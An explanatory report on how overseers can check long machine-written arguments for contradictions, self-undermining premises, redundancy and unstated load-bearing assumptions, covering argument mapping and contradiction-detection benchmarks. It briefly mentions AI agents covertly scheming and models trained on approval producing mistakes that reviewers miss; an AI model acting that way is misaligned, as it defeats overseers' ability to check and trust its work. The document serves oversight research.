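# Checking long machine-written arguments for contradictions, redundancy and hidden assumptions

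## The defects of long arguments and why overseers look for them

Language models now write research reports, investment memos, policy advice and assessments of whether other AI systems are safe. Each is an argument for a recommendation or verdict, and an overseer, who may be a person or a weaker model, has to decide whether to accept it. The overseer often cannot check the verdict directly, because no correct answer exists for comparison or because working one out would take too long. But some faults are visible in the text alone. An argument can contradict itself, remove the support for its own premises, count one reason twice, or depend on a claim that nobody argued for.

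### Arguments, premises and entailment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. Support comes in degrees, and the strongest is entailment, where the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. For example, "all humans are living beings" and "all living beings are mortal" together entail that all humans are mortal. An argument whose premises entail its conclusion is valid, and a valid argument with true premises is sound.

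Most of the reasoning in a memo or report falls short of entailment. The writer generalises from past cases, picks the best explanation of some facts, or defends a course of action, and in each case the premises could be true and the conclusion still wrong. If A and B entail C, they still do after any further premise is added, but with weaker kinds of support, adding a true statement can undermine the conclusion. Ten years of steady sales figures support a forecast for next year, for example, until the reader learns in a later paragraph that the company closed its shops in December.

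### A hospital memo

Suppose a hospital asks a language model how its radiology department, whose doctors read medical scans, should cope with rising demand. The claims in the model's memo are as follows.

- M1. Forecasts of this hospital's scan numbers have never been reliable, and nobody should rely on any of them.
- M2. Forecasts show that scan numbers will double in five years.
- M3. So the department needs a new way of handling scans.
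- M4. The options are to hire more radiologists, to enlarge the reading staff through recruitment, or to buy software that sorts scans by urgency.
- M5. Hiring radiologists costs too much.
- M6. Enlarging the staff through recruitment costs too much.
- M7. The budget is 10 million pounds.
- M8. The software costs 6 million.
- M9. Training costs 5 million, and that budget will pay for both software and training.
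- M10. So the hospital should buy the software.

This argument has four different defects, but it would probably pass for competent work if it were spread over fifteen pages with charts. It identifies a need, compares three options, rejects two on cost and gives a budget for the third.

### The four defects

M7, M8 and M9 form a contradiction, a set of claims in one text that cannot all be true. Software at 6 million and training at 5 million come to 11 million, but the budget that will pay for both is 10 million. No two of the claims conflict, so a reader who compares them only in pairs will miss the contradiction. Many contradictions are simpler. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) shows a financial document that gives a year's "free cash" as $32,813,163 in the text and $38,813,163 in the table beside it. In both cases, the reader learns that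 at least one claim is false but not which one. The hospital's budget, for example, might be 12 million. Whichever claim is false, an argument that needs all of them as premises cannot be sound, however good its individual steps are.

M1 and M2 are consistent, though they look like another contradiction. Forecasts can show a doubling and be worthless, and scan numbers can still double. But M1 removes the reader's reason to expect the doubling, and the memo offers no other support for M3, the need for a new way of handling scans. M1 is therefore a self-undermining premise, meaning one that, if accepted, removes the reason to accept another part of the same argument. Philosophers have a related distinction, due to John Pollock. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, describes a rebutting defeater as one that attacks the claim itself. An undercutting defeater instead breaks the connection between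 the claim and its evidence. A survey of local doctors who expect flat demand would rebut the prediction of a doubling, while M1 undercuts it.

M4 presents two options as three, because hiring more radiologists and enlarging the reading staff through recruitment are the same thing. M6 likewise repeats M5 in other words. This is redundancy, the presentation of one option or reason as two or more. Every sentence involved may be true, but the software appears to have beaten two alternatives when it has beaten only one. Repetition that nobody counts as a further option or reason, such as a summary at the end of a chapter, does no such harm, though a measure of plain overlap would also detect it. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system for automated research, uses such a measure to grade machine-written reports. A model compares pairs of sections and looks for repeated information, including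 paraphrased arguments.

Redundancy among reasons can be much harder to spot than it is in M5 and M6. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. All ten assume the same theory of how such agents behave. Suppose each paper has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, an invented figure. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they are all right or all wrong depending on the shared theory, the chance is one in five. A safety case that counts them as ten reasons then has something closer to one, even though the papers are not paraphrases of one another.

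The fourth defect is that the memo omits a claim it needs, that the software sorts scans accurately enough to be safe. If the software sends strokes to the back of the queue, M10 fails whatever the budget is. A load-bearing assumption is a premise, stated or not, without which the conclusion loses its support. The term comes from planning. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's 2002 book from the research organisation RAND, applies it to the assumptions on which a plan's success most heavily depends. Dewar gives the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. Two of its load-bearing assumptions are that the guest is free that evening and that the guest likes seafood, which the host may never think about.

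Leaving an assumption unstated is not in itself a defect, however. Dewar points out that any serious plan rests on dozens or hundreds of unstated assumptions, most of them trivial, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. The ones worth reporting are load-bearing and open to reasonable doubt. In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The planner was surprised but agreed to think through a downturn, and the market turned down before the company had finished. Stating an assumption is also not the same as arguing for it. M4 lists the options but gives no reason to think there are no others.

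### How a factual error differs

A plain factual error is a claim that doesn't match the world. If the supplier charges 7 million for the software, M8 is false, but rereading the memo won't reveal the error, so someone has to check the supplier's quotation.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of this kind in 1,440 memos that four AI agents wrote about 30 companies from official company documents. The researchers checked 77,272 claims against the same documents. One memo on the retailer Home Depot stated in three separate sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, but the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. A search for contradictions would have missed this error because the memo repeated it consistently.

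The same study shows that long memos often contain an error even when few of their claims are wrong. The documents refuted only 1.17% to 1.77% of each agent's claims, but between 37% and 41% of each agent's memos contained at least one refuted claim. If each of n claims is independently wrong with probability p, the chance that a memo contains an error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the agent Codex, which made about 63 claims per memo with an error rate of 1.77%, this formula gives roughly 68%. The observed figure was lower, at 37%, because Codex's errors clustered, with an average of three in each memo that had any.

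Several graders of machine-written reports explicitly separate internal faults from external ones. The instructions in *TVIR* (2026), a project on reports that mix text and images, tell the grading model to count a report's internal contradictions and to ignore whether its statements are true. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, likewise judge a report's internal logic and not its factual accuracy, because a report can cite accurate statistics and still leave its central claims unsupported.

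In practice, the two kinds of fault are not always easy to separate. One of the inconsistencies that experts planted for Lovering and colleagues is a sentence that lists revenue due in more than a year under short-term liabilities. A reader without some knowledge of accounting would not notice it. Finding one kind of fault can also lead to the other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) treats contradictory facts in the encyclopaedia as signs of an error. A contradiction narrows the search to a few sentences, which editors must then check against the original sources and correct.

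### Scalable oversight

AI researchers call their version of the overseer's problem scalable oversight. They ask how weaker overseers can supervise models on work the overseers could not check unaided. One of the two difficulties is the quantity of work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about making good use of limited human oversight. They argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code.

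The other difficulty is the overseer's skill. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of what a task requires. In its experiments, non-experts answered specialist exam questions, or questions about a long story they had five minutes to read, with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. Among other things, they could question the chatbot to check its consistency. The assisted participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The researchers could measure these gains only because both sets of questions had answer keys, which they kept from the participants.

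Many of the most important questions have no answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody can realistically get at the true answer, no accepted method would settle it, and argument can still make progress on it. One example is whether utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for wellbeing, is correct. Safety assessments raise a similar practical difficulty because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, developers cannot put a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. If developers misjudge a powerful AI system, they may not have time for such a correction.

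### Why check the argument instead of the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues propose that on such questions it is easier and less contentious to evaluate arguments than conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of wellbeing are infinite. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and people who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on that. The researchers admit that they have little theory to back the proposal and appeal instead to the record of philosophy, where few large debates have ended but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. This record gives the proposal some support, though it is much easier to agree that an argument is important than that it works. Their own collection of critiques with expert ratings tests the proposal more directly.

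The case is stronger for the defects in the hospital memo. The overseer can see that 11 exceeds 10, and that hiring radiologists is a form of recruitment, without a view on radiology software or on what the hospital should do.

The form of a model's output also affects what an overseer can check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and returns one yes or no for each law the company may have broken. An overseer can check those answers only against the records themselves, but if the model also gives an argument for each answer, the overseer can compare premises and look for gaps. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, also relies on arguments, since the judge assesses them instead of the underlying task (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive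 Proof* (2026) notes that the everyday situation is simpler, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Finding a defect in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, so the hospital may still do well to buy the software. An argument that looks sound can also have a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If so, ordinary careful reading will work less well on model-written arguments than its record on human-written ones suggests, and a useful check has to find the mistakes that such reading misses.

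### Recall and precision

A checker's recall is the share of the real defects that it finds, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real defects. Suppose a checker makes five reports on the hospital memo, which has four defects. If three reports identify different defects and two are false alarms, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. Either number alone is easy to inflate. A checker can get perfect recall by flagging every sentence and every gap, though its reports would then be useless. Reporting only the budget sum would give it perfect precision on the memo, but it would miss the other three defects.

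Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing how many defects a document has. To measure it, Lovering and colleagues had experts plant one inconsistency in each of several hundred professional documents. The best model, GPT-5, found 64% of the planted inconsistencies. Measuring precision only requires checking the inconsistencies a model reports. On 50 research papers, the researchers judged 136 of GPT-5's 196 reports (69%) to be genuine.

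They also argue that a checker with low precision can still be helpful, since inconsistencies are "often hard to find but easy to verify". That is true of the hospital's budget, where the overseer can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. It is less true of the unstated claim about the software's accuracy, because the overseer has to work out whether the conclusion depends on the assumption and whether anyone could reasonably doubt it. A checker that raises forty such assumptions per memo may take up more time than it saves.

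## Turning a long text into a map of its claims

To find a contradiction or a missing premise, a checker needs to know what claims a text makes and which claims support others. The hospital memo's claims were already numbered, but in a real report they are mixed with background and charts, and the reader often has to guess that one sentence is a reason for another. Argument mining extracts claims and their relations from ordinary prose to produce an argument map, a graph whose nodes are the claims and whose edges show when one claim supports or attacks another.

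### Building the map in stages

In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model builds the map through a series of prompts. They avoid asking for the whole map at once because they think models often lose track of structure over long stretches of text. With a model that made no mistakes, the stages for the hospital memo would go roughly like this.

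The model first splits the text into components, the passages that state a premise or a conclusion, and discards everything else. M9 contains two claims, so it becomes M9a (training costs 5 million) and M9b (the budget will pay for both software and training). The model then merges components that paraphrase each other, so M5 and M6 become one claim, that recruiting costs too much. It also rewrites each component to make sense alone, changing "that budget" in M9b, for example, to "the budget of 10 million pounds".

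Next the model picks out the main conclusion, M10, and works outward from it. Each prompt contains the full text, the list of components and one target claim, and the model answers with the components that support or attack the target. For M10 it should name M3, M4, the merged M5 and M6, and M9b. Each of these then becomes a target. For M3 the model should name M2, and for M9b it should name M7, M8 and M9a. A claim that has already been a target cannot become a premise of a later one, which keeps the map free of loops.

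Some components may still have no place on the map. M1, the warning about forecasts, is likely to be one of them, since it supports nothing in the memo. The system prompts the model to place each leftover component. M1 undercuts the step from M2 to M3, so the system draws an edge from M1 to that step instead of to a claim.

The model also classifies premises that support the same claim as linked or convergent. Linked premises support a conclusion only together, while convergent premises each support it separately. Optional stages add implicit premises and delete shortcuts. For example, if the model had attached M2 directly to M10 as well as to M3, they would delete the direct edge to M10.

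The finished map of the memo looks like this:

- M10, buy the software, rests on four linked premises: M3, M4, the merged M5 and M6, and M9b.
- M3, the need for a new way of handling scans, rests on M2 alone.
- M1 attacks the step from M2 to M3.
- M9b, that the budget covers both costs, rests on M7, M8 and M9a, which are linked.

Two of the memo's defects are much easier to see in the map than in fifteen pages of prose. The figures for the budget and the two costs are next to each other, directly beneath the claim that they fit together. The map also shows that the only support for M3 has an unanswered attack on it.

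### What the linked or convergent label decides

*CHECKWHY* (2024), a paper on verifying causal claims, writes linked and convergent premises as formulas. Linked premises have the form P₁ ∧ P₂ → C, where C follows from P₁ and P₂ together. Convergent premises have the form P₁ ∨ P₂ → C, where either premise is enough to support C. If one premise is false, a linked argument loses all its support, but a convergent argument loses only one of its reasons.

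The memo argues by elimination, so its four main premises are linked. If the hospital can afford to recruit, or doesn't need a new way of handling scans, the argument for the software fails. If the memo had instead recommended the software because a neighbouring hospital cut its waiting times with it and because the radiologists had asked for it, the premises would be convergent. The neighbour's experience would still give some support to the recommendation even if the radiologists had never asked.

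The numerical difference is also large. Suppose an argument has four premises, each with an independent 80% chance of being true. If they are linked, the support holds only if all four are true, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they are convergent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, though that one may be too weak to support the conclusion alone. A mapper that labelled M9b as convergent would make the budget contradiction look like the loss of one reason in four, when the whole recommendation depends on that reason.

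Convergent premises can still fail together if they rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, imagine ten safety papers that all assume one theory. A map shows the shared assumption only if the theory appears as a node beneath all ten.

Whether premises are linked or convergent is also one of the harder things to label correctly. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) describes the distinction as often ambiguous in real texts and leaves it to a later stage of analysis. Two annotators who rated the maps of Pirozelli and colleagues gave these labels 2.85 out of 3 on average, but they gave the same score 80% of the time, the lowest agreement for anything they rated. The diagram captions in the Pirozelli paper use "convergent" for premises that work jointly, the reverse of the paper's definition. An overseer who doubts a label can suppose that one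 premise is false and ask whether the others still give any reason to accept the conclusion.

### How well models do

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) turns 33 existing datasets into a benchmark of 46 argumentation tasks, 16 of them in argument mining, and tests eleven models. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller open models to produce complete maps of conversations. Many of the scores are F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high.

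| Study | Task | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Find the main conclusion | 42 textbook arguments, about 330 characters each | 92.5% accuracy |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Find links between claims | The same, if at least two claims matched the textbook's | 80.6% accuracy |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Find links between claims that humans had marked | Abstracts of medical trials | F1 of 51.5% |
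| Pirozelli and colleagues | The same | Student essays | F1 of 22.9% |
| Ajjour and colleagues | 16 mining tasks, averaged | Essays, court decisions, web posts and others | F1 of 59.7% (GPT-4.1) |
| Ajjour and colleagues | Mark where argumentative passages begin and end | Web posts | F1 of 21.2% (GPT-4.1), 27.0% (best model trained on the task) |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Find claims and the links between them | Televised debates, about 300 tokens each | Links: 44% precision, 22% recall |

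Some of the low scores are poor measures of understanding because they penalize small differences in where a claim starts or ends, which will rarely matter to an overseer. When Pirozelli and colleagues' system had to find the components of the student essays itself, its F1 for links fell to 0.4%, because a component counted only if it matched the human annotation exactly. When about 60% overlap in wording was enough, its F1 for the components was around 82%.

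That doesn't explain the 22.9%, since humans had already marked the claims. A specialised system from 2022 scored 55.7% on the same essays, even though it also had to find the claims. On the medical abstracts, the newer system scored 51.5% against the older one's 39.7%, but again only with the claims supplied.

Deciding which claims belong together is the difficult part. When the models in Bhargava and colleagues' study paired claims correctly, they nearly always recognised support and usually recognised attack. But they proposed few links, mostly between neighbouring claims. In two of the three collections, about a quarter of the real links joined claims at least three sentences apart, and the models failed to identify these. This is a serious weakness for finding defects, since M1 could be on page 2 of the hospital memo and M2 on page 9.

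Stronger models than the ones in these tests are now available. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the language models that Bhargava and colleagues used had only 12 to 14 billion parameters. Newer models probably do better, but the shortness of the test texts is a separate problem. The textbook arguments run to about 55 words and the conversations to a few hundred, while a fifteen-page report has perhaps 7,500.

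*Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) works on full scientific papers, 50 of them in its main case study. It does this by extracting claims sentence by sentence, using mentions of scientific entities as anchors, so it can miss claims that don't mention one. It leaves building the complete graph to future work.

### Premises and a conclusion without the graph

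A simpler approach is to reduce an argument to a list of premises and a conclusion. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this for arguments that average 269 words. A model writes the list and translates it into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the premises entail the conclusion. The model then translates the formulas back into English, and a judge model compares them with the original text. If either test fails, the model tries again with feedback.

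All the reconstructions in Ryu and colleagues' quality test were valid, but validity is easy to achieve because, when the premises don't entail the conclusion, the method can add a premise saying that if the others are true, the conclusion is true. Staying faithful to the text is harder. *ReviewScore* (2025) used an earlier version of the method on comments from peer reviewers, and human annotators rated its faithfulness 4.5 out of 5. On Ryu and colleagues' more general arguments, the earlier version still produced only valid reconstructions, but the judge preferred them to the new system's just 21% of the time, excluding ties.

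With a single prompt, GPT-5.2 did almost as well as the new system on faithfulness, winning 49% of comparisons at its highest reasoning effort. Its reconstructions were valid 81% of the time, compared with 52% with reasoning turned off.

Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, use decomposition to measure how similar two arguments are in logic rather than in wording. One prompt extracts the conclusion and another extracts the premises. The similarity of the arguments is then

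σ × (shared premises ÷ all distinct premises) + (1 − σ) × (shared consequences ÷ all distinct consequences),

where σ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the premises. Two premises count as shared if each entails the other. The consequences are a finite list of the different statements that follow from a conclusion. "The earth is round" has only itself on its list. "The earth is round and blue" has four entries: that it is round, that it is blue, that it is one or the other, and that it is both. The conclusions share one of four consequences, so the second fraction is 1/4.

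The researchers turn these similarities into coordinates, called logical embeddings, and prove that two arguments get the same coordinates only if their premises and conclusions are equivalent. The proof assumes a perfect decomposition, which a model can only approximate. In a classification test on 1,137 short arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies, logical embeddings gave F1 scores of 84% to 88%, depending on the classifier. A standard OpenAI embedding, which represents the text as a whole, gave 78% to 87%. This modest gain suggests that even a rough decomposition captures useful information.

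### How extraction errors add up

If a map has n links and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. With 20 links that are each right 95% of the time, that chance is about 36%. At the 80.6% accuracy in the textbook test, it is about 1%. For a 90% chance of a perfect 20-link map, each link would have to be right 99.5% of the time.

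A map of a long report needs more than 20 links. The investment memos that Codex wrote for Luo and colleagues contained about 63 factual claims each, and a map that connects 63 claims has at least 62 links. If each link has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all 62 are correct is about 4%.

This overstates the problem in one way, because a check seldom needs the whole map. The budget contradiction depends only on M7, M8, M9a and M9b, so a wrong link elsewhere doesn't affect it. But the system of Pirozelli and colleagues found 73% of the textbook's components, and at that rate the chance of finding all four is 28%. The real chance is probably higher, because many of the components counted as missed were sentences that the system had merged with others.

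Running the system again can show which parts of a map are doubtful. Pirozelli and colleagues saw considerable variation between runs. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026) measured this variation on a simpler task. Three models labelled each of 1,126 arguments by its main form, such as inference or proof by contradiction. Each model gave the same label in all three runs for 81% to 89% of the arguments, and the three models agreed with one another on 79%. An overseer can start with the arguments where labels differ, though matching labels can also be wrong.

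An ordinary program can catch errors in a map's form. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) took maps of 112 short texts and planted defects such as duplicate identifiers, references to missing nodes, and loops. It argues that a fixed program can be guaranteed to catch these, while a model acting as reviewer cannot, however high its recall. But such a program can't detect a well-formed link between the wrong two claims.

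### Defects that mapping can hide or create

Most mapping systems try to give a clean account of what the writer meant, but cleaning up an argument can remove the defects a checker is looking for. Merging M5 and M6 erases the evidence that the memo counted one option twice, so a search for redundancy needs the list from before the merge. Because loops are banned, a circular argument will not appear as a circle. Heldring and Torres define an argument as having consistent premises, all of them necessary, and the hospital memo meets neither condition. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several maps and choosing the most coherent, which is sensible for a textbook example but could hide the fault in an incoherent report.

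Mapping can also add defects. One of the maps that Pirozelli and colleagues publish, of an argument about the causes of the universe, lists the same implicit premise twice, word for word, although the original text never states it. A redundancy check on that map would wrongly attribute the mapper's repetition to the writer.

### Mapping first or reading the text whole

The alternative is to give a model the whole text and ask it to find defects. This keeps the wording and qualifications that a map may drop, and avoids carrying early extraction errors into later steps. The evidence on working in stages is mixed. Pirozelli and colleagues designed their stages to help with long-range structure, but didn't compare them with a single prompt. Bhargava and colleagues did, and found that producing claims and links together gave better links than extracting the claims first. They tested short texts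 and small models, so the result may not hold for reports.

The best argument for maps is that they help people notice bad reasoning. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*Graphionale*, 2026) gave 204 people puzzles along with a model's reasoning, either as text or as a map with the same content. A third of the time, the reasoning defended a wrong answer. On verbal puzzles, people with maps followed the wrong answer less often than people with text, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 on hard questions. They also found the maps more tiring and less satisfying. On visual puzzles, maps made people worse at correcting errors, which matters less for written reports.

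In that study, GPT-5.4 wrote the map first and the text came from it, so nobody had to extract a map from the text. An overseer could likewise require a model to submit a map with its report, though someone would still have to check that the two match. Size is another obstacle. One participant in an earlier design session suggested a limit of three to four layers with three to five nodes each, or at most 20 nodes, and a map of a full report would be several times larger.

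For long reports, a map is probably more useful as an index to the text than as a replacement for it. Each node should keep the original words and their location, so that an overseer can dismiss a false link by reading two passages. A missing link is more dangerous, because a checker that sees only the map cannot recover it. So it seems better to also have a model read the whole report for defects, and to map in detail only the parts that the main conclusion depends on.

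## Finding contradictions by reading the whole document

The simplest way to look for contradictions, which needs no map, is to give a model the whole document and ask for every contradiction, with the passages behind each one. The overseer then reads those passages and decides whether they really conflict.

Comparing sentences in pairs would miss the contradiction in the hospital's budget, and it also takes a lot of computation. Chen, Lyu and colleagues point out in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper* (2025) that a document with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A news story of 38 sentences has 703 pairs, and a report of 1,400 sentences has almost a million.

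### ContraDoc

*Understanding Self-Contradictions in Documents with Large Language Models* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) introduced ContraDoc, an early test of this method. It contains 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without one, drawn from news articles, stories and Wikipedia. The documents are short, at 100 to 2,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4 wrote sentences that conflicted with statements in the original text. The researchers either added such a sentence to the document or replaced the original statement with it, and human annotators confirmed that the result contradicted itself.

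Li and colleagues tested four models and found that GPT-4 did best and could outperform people, but they still judged it unreliable. The models were much better at noticing conflicts over facts than conflicts over emotions or opinions, such as a rescue team that searches for a boy "worriedly" in one sentence and "happily" in another.

ContraDoc is still difficult for recent models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. The researchers asked for a verdict and a probability but no explanation, which may have lowered its score.

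Liu and colleagues also found that detection depended heavily on how a contradiction was made. A cheaper model from Perplexity caught 91% of the contradictions made by adding a sentence but only 32% of those made by replacing one. Adding a sentence leaves the original statement in place, so the document contains both a claim and its denial. After a replacement, the new sentence conflicts only with what the rest of the text implies. Real mistakes are probably more like the replacements, since few writers make a claim and then flatly deny it.

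### FIND

FIND, a benchmark by Lovering and colleagues, is closer to an overseer's job. It has 500 documents (125 for development and 375 for testing), mostly financial or economic reports. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each, and each one took two hours on average to create, annotate and review. The median document has 35,000 tokens, and a quarter have more than 78,000.

The checking model returns a list of inconsistencies, each with the conflicting passages and an explanation. The researchers ask for a list because a model limited to one answer might report a genuine error that the document's authors had missed instead of the planted one. GPT-4.1 then compares each item with the planted error, and the checker succeeds if any item matches. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4.1's judgments agreed almost perfectly with human ones.

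GPT-5 had the highest recall, at 64%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61%. None of the other nine models exceeded 53%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models would probably do better, but GPT-6 Sol missed contradictions in the far shorter ContraDoc texts, which suggests that the problem is not solved.

Few of the planted errors resemble a contradiction in an argument:

- 204 of the 375 test errors (54%) are numeric. In one document, a school district's enrolment table gives a total of 5,155, but the rows add up to 5,208.
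- 108 (29%) are structural, such as a sentence about part-time work that refers readers to a table about occupations.
- 63 (17%) are conceptual or logical, such as the misclassified revenue described earlier.

The hospital budget example would count as numeric. A policy memo that calls a programme voluntary in one chapter and relies on compulsory enrolment in another would count as conceptual. There are so few conceptual errors that GPT-5's overall score is weak evidence of how well it would find them. Models did worse on structural errors than on the other two types, so easy arithmetic alone doesn't explain the high score.

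GPT-5 also found errors that nobody had planted. In a sample of the FIND documents, experts judged just over half of its other suggestions to be genuine inconsistencies. For the 50 language-processing research papers, the figure was 69%, as noted earlier. The papers' authors had missed all of these errors, but none changed a paper's conclusions. An overseer deciding whether to accept a recommendation may therefore get a list of real errors that have no bearing on it.

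### Hard to find, easier to confirm

Contradictions are harder to find than to confirm, because a reader has to remember a claim from one page while reading many others, without knowing which claim will matter. Once a contradiction is found, the reader only has to compare the passages. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the tables in one type of financial report for consistency takes about four hours. In FIND, GPT-5 returned about three suggestions per document. A reader can confirm the enrolment error by adding five numbers.

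Some suggestions are harder to settle. When the financial experts independently graded GPT-5's unplanted suggestions as real, not real or unsure, they agreed on only 59%. The two researchers who graded the suggestions on the language papers agreed on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.31 for the financial experts and 0.38 for the researchers. Both groups had to discuss their disagreements to reach a final verdict.

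Some of the disagreement probably comes from loose wording. If a report says that costs "fell sharply" and later gives a drop of 4%, readers may differ on whether that is a contradiction. The experts also counted some suggestions as useful that weren't strict inconsistencies, which raised the share of worthwhile suggestions on FIND to about two thirds. An overseer can likewise ask the writer to clarify a passage without first deciding whether it is contradictory.

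### Length and distance

GPT-5's recall was generally lower on longer documents:

| Documents in FIND | Average length in tokens | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% |
| Credit analyses of planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% |
| Companies' quarterly reports | 63,000 | 73% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% |
| Local governments' bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% |

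GPT-5 did better on the quarterly reports than on the much shorter credit analyses, so length isn't the only thing that affects performance. Lovering and colleagues found that, after accounting for the source and the type of error, recall for each of the two best models was 2.6 percentage points lower for every extra 10,000 tokens. This is a correlation, so some other feature of long documents could be responsible.

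A fifteen-page report has roughly 10,000 tokens, about as many as the labour statistics reports, where GPT-5 found 87% of the errors. But those reports contain only a few tables and straightforward analysis, so recall on a complicated argument of the same length would probably be lower.

Li and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often missed contradictions in unfamiliar texts, particularly when the conflicting statements were far apart. Models may have a similar weakness, since the ones Bhargava and colleagues tested failed to connect related claims only a few sentences apart. Conflicting passages can be further apart in a longer document, and the FIND results don't separate the effects of distance and length.

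Checking a report one part at a time makes each reading shorter but misses contradictions between parts. If the report is split into five equal parts, two passages at random positions have only a one-in-five chance of being in the same part. The checker would still need to read the whole report, or at least compare the main claims of different parts.

### Improving on a single prompt

Two methods try to correct specific failures of a single prompt. Chen and colleagues noticed that small models often give different answers when they reason step by step about the same document several times. On each run, the model focuses on a different handful of sentences and ignores the rest.

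The researchers first trained the models to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward has three parts:

- **Format.** The model gets 1 point for laying out its reasoning and answer correctly.
- **Coverage.** It gets the number of sentences mentioned in its reasoning, divided by the number in the document.
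- **Accuracy.** If the document has a contradiction with n conflicting sentences, a correct verdict that cites m of them earns 1 + m/n. A correct verdict that cites none of them costs a point, and a wrong verdict earns 0. If the document has no contradiction, a correct verdict earns 1.

Because of the penalty, a model does better to miss a contradiction than to guess that one exists without locating it.

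On ContraDoc, this training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 38.5% to 51.1%. The model got credit for a contradictory document only if it also located the contradiction. The share of documents on which two runs were both right or both wrong rose from 59.6% to 76.2%. In its reasoning, the model mentioned 24.5% of a document's sentences before reinforcement learning and 84.9% afterwards.

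These gains are less impressive than they look, because about half of the documents are clean and a model that always answered no would reach almost 50% accuracy. Training raised precision from 40% to 52%, but recall only from 43% to 45%, so the model mostly learned to raise fewer false alarms. Without the coverage reward, the same training reached 49.6% accuracy, so the reward added only 1.5 points. A model can also earn this reward by citing a range of sentences without examining them closely.

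Models also tend to stop after finding one contradiction. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on joined pairs of ContraDoc documents, so that each new document had two planted sentences. Even with results pooled from several runs per document, GPT-4o quoted both planted sentences in under 5% of the documents and exactly one in about 69%.

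Their remedy is to redact and retry:

1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and, if so, to quote the conflicting sentences.
2. Delete the quoted sentences and ask again about what remains.
3. Repeat until the model reports no contradiction.
4. Give the model all the quoted sentences and ask it to keep those that are truly inconsistent, with at least one kept.

On the original ContraDoc, GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence in 53.6% of the contradictory documents when given a single prompt. Retries raised the success rate to 63.4%, but also raised the average number of sentences quoted per document from 2.1 to 6.4. The final filter lowered the average to 2.3 and the success rate to 57.1%. An overseer who can read six sentences per document may therefore prefer to skip the filter.

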